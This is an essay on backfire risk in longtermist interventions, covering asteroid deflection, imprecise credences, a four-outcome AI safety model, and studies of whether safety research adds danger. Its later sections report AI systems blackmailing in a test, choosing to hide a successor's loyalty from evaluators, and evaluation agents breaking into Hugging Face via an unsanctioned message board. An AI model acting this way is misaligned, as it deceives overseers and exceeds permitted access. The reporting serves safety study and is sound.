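# Backfire risk and whether any longtermist intervention is robustly good

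## What it means for an intervention to be robust or to backfire

Planetary defence, the effort to find asteroids on course to strike Earth and deflect them, could backfire even though it looks about as clearly good as any project could. The technology that can turn an asteroid away from Earth can also turn a harmless one towards it. For this reason, Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued against building the means of deflection in advance, although an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people, most of them through hunger and disease. They put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the coming century at one in a few thousand, and thought a comparable catastrophe caused by misuse was probably much more likely. They calculated that nuclear charges with a total yield of about 60 megatons could steer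 one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into Earth in 2070. They advised governments to survey the sky but leave deflection until someone found a threatening object, since there would probably be decades of warning. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* returned to this "deflection dilemma" after NASA's DART spacecraft struck an asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit.

Asteroid defence is also a standard example in the case for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, when deciding what to do. *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, defines the far future as everything from about a century after the decision onwards. Its main estimate of the number of future people is 10²⁴, and its most cautious estimate is 10¹⁴. Even on the cautious estimate, cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth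 of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million lives. Longtermists therefore look for interventions (research programmes, laws, campaigns, donations or any other deliberate effort to improve the future) that shift such risks a little. The most common examples are AI safety work, pandemic prevention and nuclear risk reduction.

Greaves and MacAskill call asteroid defence a "relatively robust example", by which they seem to mean mainly that its numbers are more reliable than most. The dispute over backfire concerns a stricter sense, in which an intervention is robust if it is better than a stated alternative under every reasonable way of weighing the evidence.

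### Sign, backfire and backfire pathways

An intervention's sign is positive if its total effect is good compared with a stated alternative, and negative if it is bad. The alternative has to be stated first because the sign can depend on it. For example, paying for a telescope may be better than wasting the money but worse than paying for a vaccine. An intervention backfires if it does more harm than good overall. A harmful side effect alone is called a backfire pathway, and the sign remains unknown until someone weighs the harm against the benefit.

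An imaginative critic can find a way for almost any project to cause harm, so finding one does little to settle whether the project is harmful overall. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a reply to Sagan aimed at philanthropists, accepts that technology for deflecting asteroids could be used to aim them at Earth, but disputes how much this matters. An asteroid would make a poor weapon because it takes months to arrive, everyone can see it coming, and it destroys friend and foe together. Defenders could also deflect it, which is easier than aiming it because they only need it to miss Earth. People bent on mass killing have cheaper means, such as engineered pathogens. Founders Pledge considers asteroid weapons unlikely, though they might become more likely if people settled other parts of the Solar System.

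That is a good answer on the military merits, but even a "low" likelihood of misuse could be enough to make asteroid tracking harmful on balance. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which tracks large near-Earth asteroids and had cost $71 million by 2012, lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent, or about one chance in three billion over the whole budget. But an attacker would need the same catalogue. Sagan and Ostro estimated that with a nearly complete inventory it might take only a few years to find a suitable asteroid and send it into Earth. If the survey raised the chance of extinction through misuse by more than one in three billion, it did net harm on that estimate. The catalogue would also help defenders notice a tampered orbit. The survey may well have been a good idea, but whether it did more good than harm depends on the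 size of the risk from misuse, which nobody can estimate.

### Expected value and sets of probabilities

Such comparisons usually use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a programme is worth 10 units if it helps and −10 if it backfires, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the programme has a 0.6 probability of helping and a 0.4 probability of backfiring, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so it is better than doing nothing.

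A choice with positive expected value can still end horribly. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, later a cathedral music director, who said he had once rescued another boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler. If the story is true, the rescue had catastrophic results, but it was still the right thing to do given everything Kühberger could have known. When longtermists and their critics argue about an intervention's sign, they mostly mean the sign of its expected value, given what people know when they choose.

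The problem is the 0.6, which is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Data can justify a precise credence about a well-studied disease, but not about the effect of a new law on the next ten thousand years, for which 0.5 or 0.7 would be just as easy to defend. Some philosophers therefore represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, called a representor, instead of a single function. Such a person is said to have imprecise credences. Other philosophers hold that a rational person must settle on one number, however thin the evidence.

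If the evidence allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.75 that the programme helps, its expected value ranges from −2 at 0.4 to +5 at 0.75. One decision rule for such cases is maximality, under which an agent prefers A to B only if A has the higher expected value on every probability function the evidence allows. The programme has a higher expected value than doing nothing on some of these functions and a lower one on others, so under this rule it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

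The programme and doing nothing are not equally good either. If they were, adding a guaranteed bonus of 1 unit to the programme would make it better than doing nothing. But with the bonus, the range runs from −1 to +6, so the improved programme still fails to beat doing nothing. It does beat the original programme, even though their ranges overlap, because the comparison is made function by function and the improved programme is worth exactly one unit more on every function.

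The maximality rule has drawbacks, which Mogensen illustrates with a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. In a version with weather, one bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. For someone whose credence in rain runs from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet's expected value ranges from −$5 to +$10. The rule lets this person decline the first bet and then the second, and so miss out on a guaranteed $5.

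A rival rule is to choose the act whose worst expected value is highest. This avoids the trap for anyone who plans ahead, but it requires people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct. A second rival, the liberal rule, permits an act only if it comes out best on at least one function in the set. It agrees with maximality when there are two options but can be stricter when there are more. Mogensen claims only that he knows of no rule that is better than maximality all things considered, and that nobody should therefore draw conclusions that depend on maximality being false.

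### Simple and complex cluelessness

The endless unforeseeable effects that all actions have do not explain why anyone's credences about a good deed would be so spread out. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) distinguishes two situations that are easy to confuse.

Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays her, and a few other people, by some seconds. The delays alter who meets whom and when couples conceive, and therefore which children exist. Those children do things that other children would not have done, and the effects continue for centuries. These effects probably do not cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, a series of steps each equally likely to go up or down by one. The expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, and after 10,000 steps it is about 80. So the helper cannot know whether helping will turn out for the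 best.

The unpredictable long-run effects of helping someone hardly matter to the decision whether to help. For any story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. The two stories deserve equal credence, so their contributions to the difference in expected value cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and regards it as harmless.

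The argument relies on a principle of indifference, which says that possibilities with equal evidential support deserve equal credence. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. For example, it gives a book of unknown colour a one-half chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller chance if each colour is a separate option. Greaves concedes that nobody has yet formulated the right restriction, but she argues that some restricted version must hold because people rely on one whenever they draw conclusions from a medical trial.

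In complex cluelessness, by contrast, there are some reasons to think that one act would systematically tend to have much better unforeseeable consequences than another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving children may enlarge the population, or may lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population may be a burden or a benefit. Foreign money for health care might weaken the pressure on a government to provide its own. These considerations are not symmetric. An argument that the world is overpopulated differs in kind from an argument that it is underpopulated, and the existence of both is no reason to give each a probability of one half. In discussions of longtermism, "cluelessness" usually means complex cluelessness about an act's total consequences.

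Greaves was unsure how much this problem matters. Choosing a degree, taking a job and having children all have the same structure, and most people make these choices without anguish. She suggested that effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) may be making too much of it. The comparison is partly fair, but someone who picks a degree rarely claims that the choice is robustly better for the whole of the future.

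### Why even two charities are hard to rank

Mogensen combined these ideas in an example designed to look absurd. The Against Malaria Foundation buys and distributes bednets at about $4.50 each, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved a young child's life for roughly $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. One such child, Miles Scott, spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. It seems obvious that anyone who wants to do the most good should fund bednets instead.

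Mogensen's argument against that conclusion begins with longtermism. He holds that, on any reasonable probability function, almost all of the difference in expected value between two acts lies in the far future, because even a minute change in the risk of extinction outweighs all nearer effects. Studies disagree about whether lower child mortality reduces births enough to offset its effect on population. A larger population may put more strain on the environment and also produce more inventions, and nobody knows how either would affect the risk of extinction. A reasonable set of probability functions will therefore include at least one on which the wishes have higher expected value than the nets. By the maximality rule, an impartial donor need not prefer either option.

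The weak point of the argument is its claim that a rational person's credences must be so spread out, which Mogensen admits he cannot prove. No accepted theory links evidence to the width of the set of probability functions, and the argument rests largely on intuition, though he thinks the intuition is strong enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny it. The result also depends on the available options. An agent who may choose the wishes when nets are the only alternative may lose that permission if a third charity is added that does better than the wishes on every probability function. The most troublesome step also doesn't apply to a donor who cares only about the next few decades.

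Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he lacks a decision theory that yields those rankings, takes the far future seriously and does not understate the uncertainty. He doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future would do better than bed nets, because nobody can observe whether they work over centuries.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

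The considerations about bednets are all familiar. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that Mogensen's paper understates the problem by leaving out crucial considerations that nobody has yet discovered.

This gap is called unawareness, which means not having conceived of some relevant possibilities, or having conceived of them only in coarse outline. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 wanted to replace gases that poisoned people or caught fire. Damage to the ozone layer had not occurred to them, even as an improbable outcome, and scientists worked out the mechanism only in the 1970s. In longtermist work, it is more common to have conceived of the possibilities in coarse outline. "Humanity settles other planets" covers an enormous variety of futures, some wonderful and some dreadful, and anyone who assigns it a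 single value is averaging over things they cannot picture.

A planner can add a catch-all hypothesis to the list of possibilities, to cover everything they have not thought of. It is hard to assign this hypothesis a probability and harder to assign it a value, because nobody can examine the possibilities it covers. Unawareness is therefore one source of cluelessness, though people can be clueless without it. Whether unawareness defeats every claim of robustness is a separate question.

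### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

An intervention can go wrong at two points, which DiGiovanni separates in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025) using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention has outcome robustness if the result it aims at would be good, all things considered. It has implementation robustness if it makes that result more likely and does not cause larger harm elsewhere. DiGiovanni treats robustness as a matter of degree, with an intervention being more robust the less the case for it depends on factors that are unusually hard to estimate.

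A town might build a bypass to get cars out of its high street. Outcome robustness fails if the shops depend so heavily on passing trade that a quiet high street would leave the town worse off. The bypass would then do more harm as it diverted more traffic.

Now suppose that a quiet high street really would be good for the town. Implementation can still fail if the new road attracts so many extra drivers that the centre ends up busier than before. It can also fail if the centre does become quiet but the road blocks a stream and floods a neighbouring village. The flood is an off-target effect, meaning an effect on something the intervention doesn't aim to change. DiGiovanni warns that people tend to check one kind of robustness and assume the other, and that even those who ask whether a project will achieve its aim often forget to ask about off-target effects.

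His own examples come from AI. One is a doubt about the outcome, since it is unclear whether a future in which humans settle space would be better than one in which AI systems with other goals do. The others are doubts about implementation. AI safety work might make companies complacent and so raise the risk it aims to lower, or it might raise the chance of a war between great powers. Sagan and Ostro's worry was also about implementation, because they feared that deflection technology would cause more impacts but had no doubt that fewer would be better.

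### Unknown sign and fading effects

A separate objection to longtermism, often raised alongside the backfire worry, is that the effects of present actions may fade, so that after a century or two it makes no difference what anyone did. Greaves rejects the version that compares consequences to ripples on a pond, because the effects of the children in her example don't shrink over time. But the predictable part of the effects might fade. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, the hypothesis that differences in expected value between available actions shrink with time, fast enough for near-term effects to dominate.

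They reply that some states of the world persist. Extinction is the clearest case, because humanity would not evolve a second time. Rule by an immortal AI system might be another. A lock-in is an event after which a feature of civilisation stays fixed for a very long time, and an action that changes the odds between a better lock-in and a worse one has expected effects that do not fade. This is a strong reply to the washing-out hypothesis, but it does not address the worry about backfire, because if a well-meant project makes the worse state more likely, that effect lasts just as long.

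The two objections also lead to different advice. If effects fade, the far-future part of the total falls in a narrow range around zero, so near-term benefits decide the comparison and funding bednets is easily better than granting wishes. If effects last but we don't know whether they are good or bad, the range extends far on both sides of zero, and a modest near-term benefit can't make the total positive across all of it. A skeptic may raise either objection against longtermism, but they don't both apply to the same choice, because Mogensen's puzzle about the two charities doesn't arise if the effects fade.

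## A worked AI safety case in which small changes reverse the verdict

Greaves and MacAskill think imprecise credences do not undermine the case for longtermism. They believe no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which work to reduce the risk from AI saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. If that is right, such work has positive expected value on every reasonable function, and the maximality rule favours it over wasting the money. They find this somewhat less clear than the claim that nobody with a single precise credence could reasonably put the figure so low.

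Experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1% and 10%. Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% for the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The money then lowers the risk by one chance in 100,000. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, every $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, whereas $100 spent on bednets saves about 0.025 lives. To bring the figure for AI work down to 0.001 lives, a pessimist would have to keep 10¹⁴, the lowest population estimate, and cut both the risk of catastrophe and the share of that risk that $1 billion averts to 0.001%. Greaves and MacAskill find that combination unreasonable, though they admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

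Greaves and MacAskill calculate each of these figures by multiplying three quantities (people, risk and share averted), none of which they allow to fall below zero. A pessimist can therefore conclude only that the work achieves very little, not that it does harm. The hundred-thousandfold gap between 100 lives and 0.001 gives no protection against backfire. As with the asteroid survey, an equally large risk added by another route would cancel the whole benefit, however many people the future holds. Greaves and MacAskill discuss this possibility briefly, and consider it too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to be counterproductive.

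DiGiovanni (2025) quotes their claim in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* and argues that it significantly understates the potential for backfire. He supports this with a small model in which every quantity can vary and the total can be negative.

### The four-outcome model

DiGiovanni's example is work meant to prevent harm from a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers didn't intend. He supposes that civilisation will soon lock in one of a few long-run outcomes, and that the work matters mainly by changing how likely each one is. In three of the outcomes, a civilisation from Earth fixes its values and then settles space. Those values belong to rogue AIs that have taken power from humans, to relatively benevolent humans, or to relatively malevolent humans. The fourth outcome covers everything else, including a war that destroys civilisation first.

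Write Δp for the change the work makes to an outcome's probability, compared with doing nothing, and v for that outcome's value. The work's effect on expected value is then

Δp(rogue) × v(rogue) + Δp(benevolent) × v(benevolent) + Δp(malevolent) × v(malevolent) + Δp(else) × v(else).

For example, moving one percentage point of probability from an outcome worth 0.5 to an outcome worth 1 changes the expected value by −0.01 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = +0.005. The four outcomes cover every possibility, so the changes in their probabilities must sum to zero. Adding the same amount to all four values therefore doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the gaps between them.

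DiGiovanni assigns these ranges:

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Everything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The work might cut the chance of a rogue outcome by two percentage points, directly and by inspiring others to join in. It might instead raise that chance by one point, for instance if it speeds up AI development or makes companies complacent. The range for benevolent humans is roughly the reverse, because DiGiovanni finds it plausible that benevolent humans would be in charge if AIs were not. The range for everything else is the widest because the work might affect races between AI developers, and a race might end in a war with new weapons of mass destruction.

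The values vary because each outcome covers many different worlds. A rogue AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might take over but leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. If the paperclip world were worth 0 and the other world 1, someone who gave them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would value the rogue outcome at 0.2, and someone who reversed the weights would value it at 0.8. DiGiovanni sees no evidence that would settle which weights to use.

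He defines the range for the rogue outcome as 0 to 1 and measures the other outcomes on that scale. Benevolent humans might do much better than a rogue AI, or they might be unusually stubborn about philosophy and lock in their values after too little reflection. He gives malevolent humans low values because some human motives are frightening. If nobody from Earth settles space, alien civilisations might, and the results could be better or worse.

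A future run by rogue AIs might have some value, perverse as that may seem. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI which took over might settle the stars with an enormous workforce of other AIs, whose welfare could matter morally. They avoid the question of how good such a future would be by counting only catastrophes at least as bad as extinction, but that leaves open which AI takeovers are that bad.

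### Three reversals

DiGiovanni picks three pairs of estimates from within his ranges. In each pair, changing one or two numbers turns a benefit into a harm. Each cell below shows a change in probability multiplied by a value.

| Estimate | Rogue AI | Benevolent humans | Malevolent humans | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent future worth 2.0 | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 2.0 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | +0.0058 |
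| Benevolent future worth 0.2 | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 0.2 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | −0.0122 |
| Rogue outcome less likely | −0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.010 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Rogue outcome more likely | 0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.020 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| Probability moves to benevolent humans | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.002 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| Most of it moves elsewhere | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0004 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0.0016 × −0.2 | −0.0003 |

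In the top two rows, the work fully achieves its immediate aim and cuts the chance of a rogue outcome by two percentage points. With the benevolent future worth 2.0, the total is −0.014 + 0.020 − 0.0002 + 0 = +0.0058. Lowering only that value, to 0.2, shrinks the second term to 0.002 and brings the total to −0.0122. DiGiovanni uses this pair to show a failure of outcome robustness, in which the work prevents an outcome that was better than the one that replaces it.

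The verdict flips while the benevolent future is still worth much more than the rogue one. The total reaches zero when the benevolent future is worth 1.42, about twice the 0.7 assigned to the rogue outcome. This happens because only half of the two points taken from the rogue outcome go to benevolent humans, while nearly all of the rest goes to "everything else", which is assigned no value here. DiGiovanni's ranges force a split of this kind. They allow the rogue outcome to lose two points but benevolent humans to gain only one, although his stated reason for the second range is that benevolent humans are the likely alternative to rogue AI. If both points went to benevolent humans, the total would stay positive as long as their future was worth more than 0.7.

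The middle pair shows a failure of implementation robustness, in which the work raises the risk it was meant to lower. The chance of a rogue outcome rises by half a percentage point instead of falling by half a point, and the increase comes from the probability of the other outcomes. The rogue outcome is worth 0 in both rows, so its term contributes nothing. The total falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045 because outcomes worth 0.5 lose another percentage point of probability, which subtracts 0.005.

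Implementation also fails in the bottom pair, but through an off-target effect. In both rows, the chance of a rogue outcome falls by 0.2 percentage points and benevolent humans remain much better than rogue AI, but the rows differ in where that probability goes. The work does good if all of it goes to benevolent humans, but slight harm if four fifths of it goes to everything else, which is worth −0.2. On these values, at least three eighths of the probability has to reach benevolent humans for the work to break even, so someone could measure the fall in takeover risk perfectly and still be wrong about whether the work does good or harm.

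### When success is ten times as likely as failure

The ranges in that model are wide, and a reader may suspect that the result depends entirely on their width. DiGiovanni also gives a simpler example with assumptions much more favorable to the intervention. The intervention moves 10% of probability from the rogue outcome to the benevolent one, and only 1% from the rogue outcome to the malevolent one. The ranking of the outcomes is also clear, with the benevolent future worth between 70 and 75, the rogue future between 40 and 65, and the malevolent future between 0 and 30.

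With the middle value of each range, the work does a lot of good:

0.10 × (72.5 − 52.5) + 0.01 × (15 − 52.5) = 2 − 0.375 = +1.625.

Now take 70 for the benevolent future, 65 for the rogue one and 0 for the malevolent one, all of which the ranges allow:

0.10 × (70 − 65) + 0.01 × (0 − 65) = 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15.

The work is ten times as likely to bring about the better replacement as the worse one, but here the worse one loses thirteen times as much value as the better one gains. So Greaves and MacAskill could be right that such work is more likely to succeed than to backfire, and it could still be unclear whether its expected value is positive or negative. They would also need to show that the harm from failure is not much larger than the benefit from success.

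The example is fragile, though, because the total is negative only when all three values are close to the least favourable ends of their ranges. Drawing the values uniformly and independently would give a negative total only about once in 730 draws. Under the maximality rule, those combinations still prevent the work from counting as better than doing nothing.

### How much the numbers can bear

DiGiovanni writes that his numbers are "pulled out of thin air", but he argues that this supports his case, because a single number in place of each range would be even more arbitrary. This is a fair answer to anyone who offers a precise estimate instead, but a weaker one to someone who accepts ranges and thinks his are too wide. He gives reasons for each range to extend in both directions, but no method for deciding where it should stop.

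The result depends on where the ranges end. Using the midpoint of every range in the four-outcome model gives a total of about +0.0019, so a person who averaged would do the safety work. DiGiovanni objects that averaging, even with equal weights, requires knowledge nobody has. A defender of averaging can reply by asking why the most extreme estimates should count at all, let alone be enough to block a verdict.

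A defender can also accept each range but reject some of the combinations. DiGiovanni assumes, to keep the model simple, that the values of the outcomes vary independently, but they may not. Someone who thinks that settling space would go well because advanced minds tend to cooperate has a reason to raise the values of several outcomes together, which limits how much the gaps between them vary. The change in probability for malevolent humans is also loosely constrained. It is whatever remains after the other three changes, so the ranges taken at face value would let that outcome gain or lose up to 4.6 percentage points, more than any other, and none of his reasons supports so large a change. DiGiovanni says he would welcome arguments that a more detailed model allows a verdict after all.

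The size of the changes, however, doesn't matter much, because dividing all four by the same number leaves the sign of the result unchanged. The model's two-point cut in the chance of a rogue outcome is 2,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion, but an ordinary donor who moves probability in the same proportions has a small effect whose sign is just as uncertain.

Three of the six estimates come out positive, and DiGiovanni concludes that the work is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. He does not treat inaction as the safer choice. A single estimate that is reasonable as a whole and has a negative total would refute Greaves and MacAskill's claim, so they have to rule out every such estimate. They could do this by showing that the rogue outcome is the worst of the four and that the work reduces only that outcome's probability. Under the formula, the total would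 then be positive whatever the exact numbers.

Both conditions are hard to meet. The second fails if the work makes any of the other outcomes less likely. The first fails if malevolent humans could do worse than a rogue AI, and Greaves and MacAskill describe how that might happen. An authoritarian leader who gained control of a superintelligent AI could use it to crush all opposition, then give it his own goals and hand over power before he died. An AI that reliably does what its owner wants would suit such a leader. To rule out a negative total, a defender of the work would have to show that it makes this outcome no more likely, or that the added risk is too small to outweigh the benefit.

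## AI safety research and testing that may add to the danger

The numbers in DiGiovanni's four-outcome model are guesses, but there is evidence about some ways real safety work could do harm. One long-running dispute is over reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop and AI companies now use in their products.

### Human feedback and faster development

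In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. This makes the chatbot less likely to give dangerous advice, but also more useful. Critics worry that a more useful chatbot will sell better and attract investment in more powerful models, which may arrive before anyone knows how to control them.

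Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because it is hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions and because a system might behave well until nobody could stop it. But the more ambitious methods he had in mind also learn from expensive human judgements, which most researchers then thought was impractical. He thought it was hard to work productively on the harder problems until someone had built the basic version.

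Christiano defended this work soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He argued that human feedback had so far added little to AI companies' profits, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would eventually have adopted the method anyway. If researchers had avoided it, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden jump. In what he called a wild guess, he estimated that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

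One critic replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because many more people could easily use it, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had already become. The disagreement shrank once it became clear that the critic was counting $200 billion to $500 billion a year as AI investment, which made $10 billion only 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that such an increase could bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up AI progress three to five times as much per dollar as other AI spending.

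If losing even a few weeks of preparation time raised the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, that would cancel the entire benefit Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion of safety spending. It is unclear whether the speed-up was bad, though, since Christiano thinks it was plausibly good for the public to take notice of AI earlier.

If companies would have adopted the method anyway, the work did less harm, but it also did less good, as another critic pointed out. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and differently still matters, but that applies equally to the harm. The debate provides good reason to think the work did some harm, but doesn't settle whether the benefit was larger.

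Newer results strengthen the case for a benefit. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved OpenAI models' scores on dozens of standard tests of aligned behaviour. The improvement extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. How much these scores matter depends on what the tests measure.

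### Safety scores that track general ability

If a safety benchmark mostly rewards ability, a company can raise its score just by building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks do mostly reward ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which came to 70.8%. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical.

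Two of the benchmarks measure how well a model satisfies human preferences, which many companies treat as a form of alignment. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The computing power used in training predicted the rankings about equally well.

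Ren and colleagues point out that the capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. Comparing against that figure slightly exaggerates the overlap, because a single test tends to correlate better with a combined score than with another single test. The 70.8% figure implies that a typical capability test had a correlation of about 84% with the combined score. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, while Chatbot Arena's is clearly lower.

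Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. Their finding weakens the defence of human feedback, because a better score may only show that a model is good at what customers want. But it doesn't show that safety research causes harm. A correlation across models can't show whether a particular project made AI more capable, and neither of these benchmarks tests whether a model would seize power if it could. The finding mostly suggests that some work labelled as safety is less beneficial than its scores imply, so a smaller harm would be enough to outweigh the benefit.

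Some methods do improve safety independently of general ability. Ren and colleagues mention earlier work that made models more robust without making them more capable in general. A 2026 experiment on training data, designed to test another way safety work might backfire, found large gains in safety scores while general ability scores fell slightly, so greater ability cannot explain the gains.

### Warnings about AI as training data

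Language models learn from internet text, which includes science fiction about evil machines and safety researchers' descriptions of how an AI might deceive its makers. A model might learn from this text that AIs behave badly, and then behave badly itself when someone addresses it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. If this happens, publishing warnings about AI may help cause the behavior they describe.

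After its model Claude resorted to blackmail in a test, the AI company Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This explanation came after the fact, and it is hard to isolate the influence of one kind of text on a finished model.

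Tice and colleagues isolated the effect of training text about AI by training language models from scratch and varying only that text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text from which a filter had removed the documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the total. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. AIs behaved badly in the documents invented for one model and well in those for the other.

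Each model then chose between two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the designing AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

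| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the model choose the misaligned action much less often, which supports the hypothesis. Adding bad examples had a weaker effect, raising the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on the questions the documents covered and not at all on the others. The improvement from adding good examples was much larger than the harm from adding bad ones.

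Companies train their models further before releasing them. When Tice and colleagues did the same, the harm from the bad examples disappeared, and the model that had learned from them chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. This may be because a model has to learn what bad behaviour is before further training can target it. However, some versions that received the bad examples only late in their initial training stayed worse.

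The experiment shows that text about AI can affect a small model's behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether AI safety writing does net harm. The filter removed novels and news along with safety papers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the papers. The added stories of misaligned AI amounted to more than five billion tokens (words or pieces of words), probably far more than safety researchers have ever published. The good examples also depended on knowledge of the danger, since many describe an AI that considers and rejects a harmful action, which somebody first had to think of.

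### How well the remedy holds up

If stories about well-behaved AIs reliably made models safer, companies could leave the warnings online and add better examples. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that documents about Claude's constitution (its written principles) and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour in tests that did not resemble the training text. In another Anthropic experiment, models first learned from documents explaining the rules they should follow and then from examples of good behaviour. They did better than models trained on the examples alone, whether there were 1,250 examples or 80,000.

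OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the work of Tice and colleagues and found that the benefits tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In most settings, stories of misaligned AI improved behaviour as much as stories of aligned AI did. These results weaken the case for the remedy, but they also make the original worry less convincing.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few contrary examples could undo a model's training to behave well. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter whatever the cost. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the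 model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%.

In conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often. The remedy itself could therefore backfire, because a company that judged a model by its stated principles could be wrongly reassured and release it. Baines and colleagues relied mainly on one invented setting and usually ran each condition only once, and they expect that leading companies have better methods. They conclude that there isn't enough public evidence to be confident that the remedy solves the main difficulties of alignment.

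### Tests and repairs that cause damage

Testers have to let an AI system try something dangerous to find out whether it can do it, and if they fail to contain it, the test can cause the harm they wanted to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

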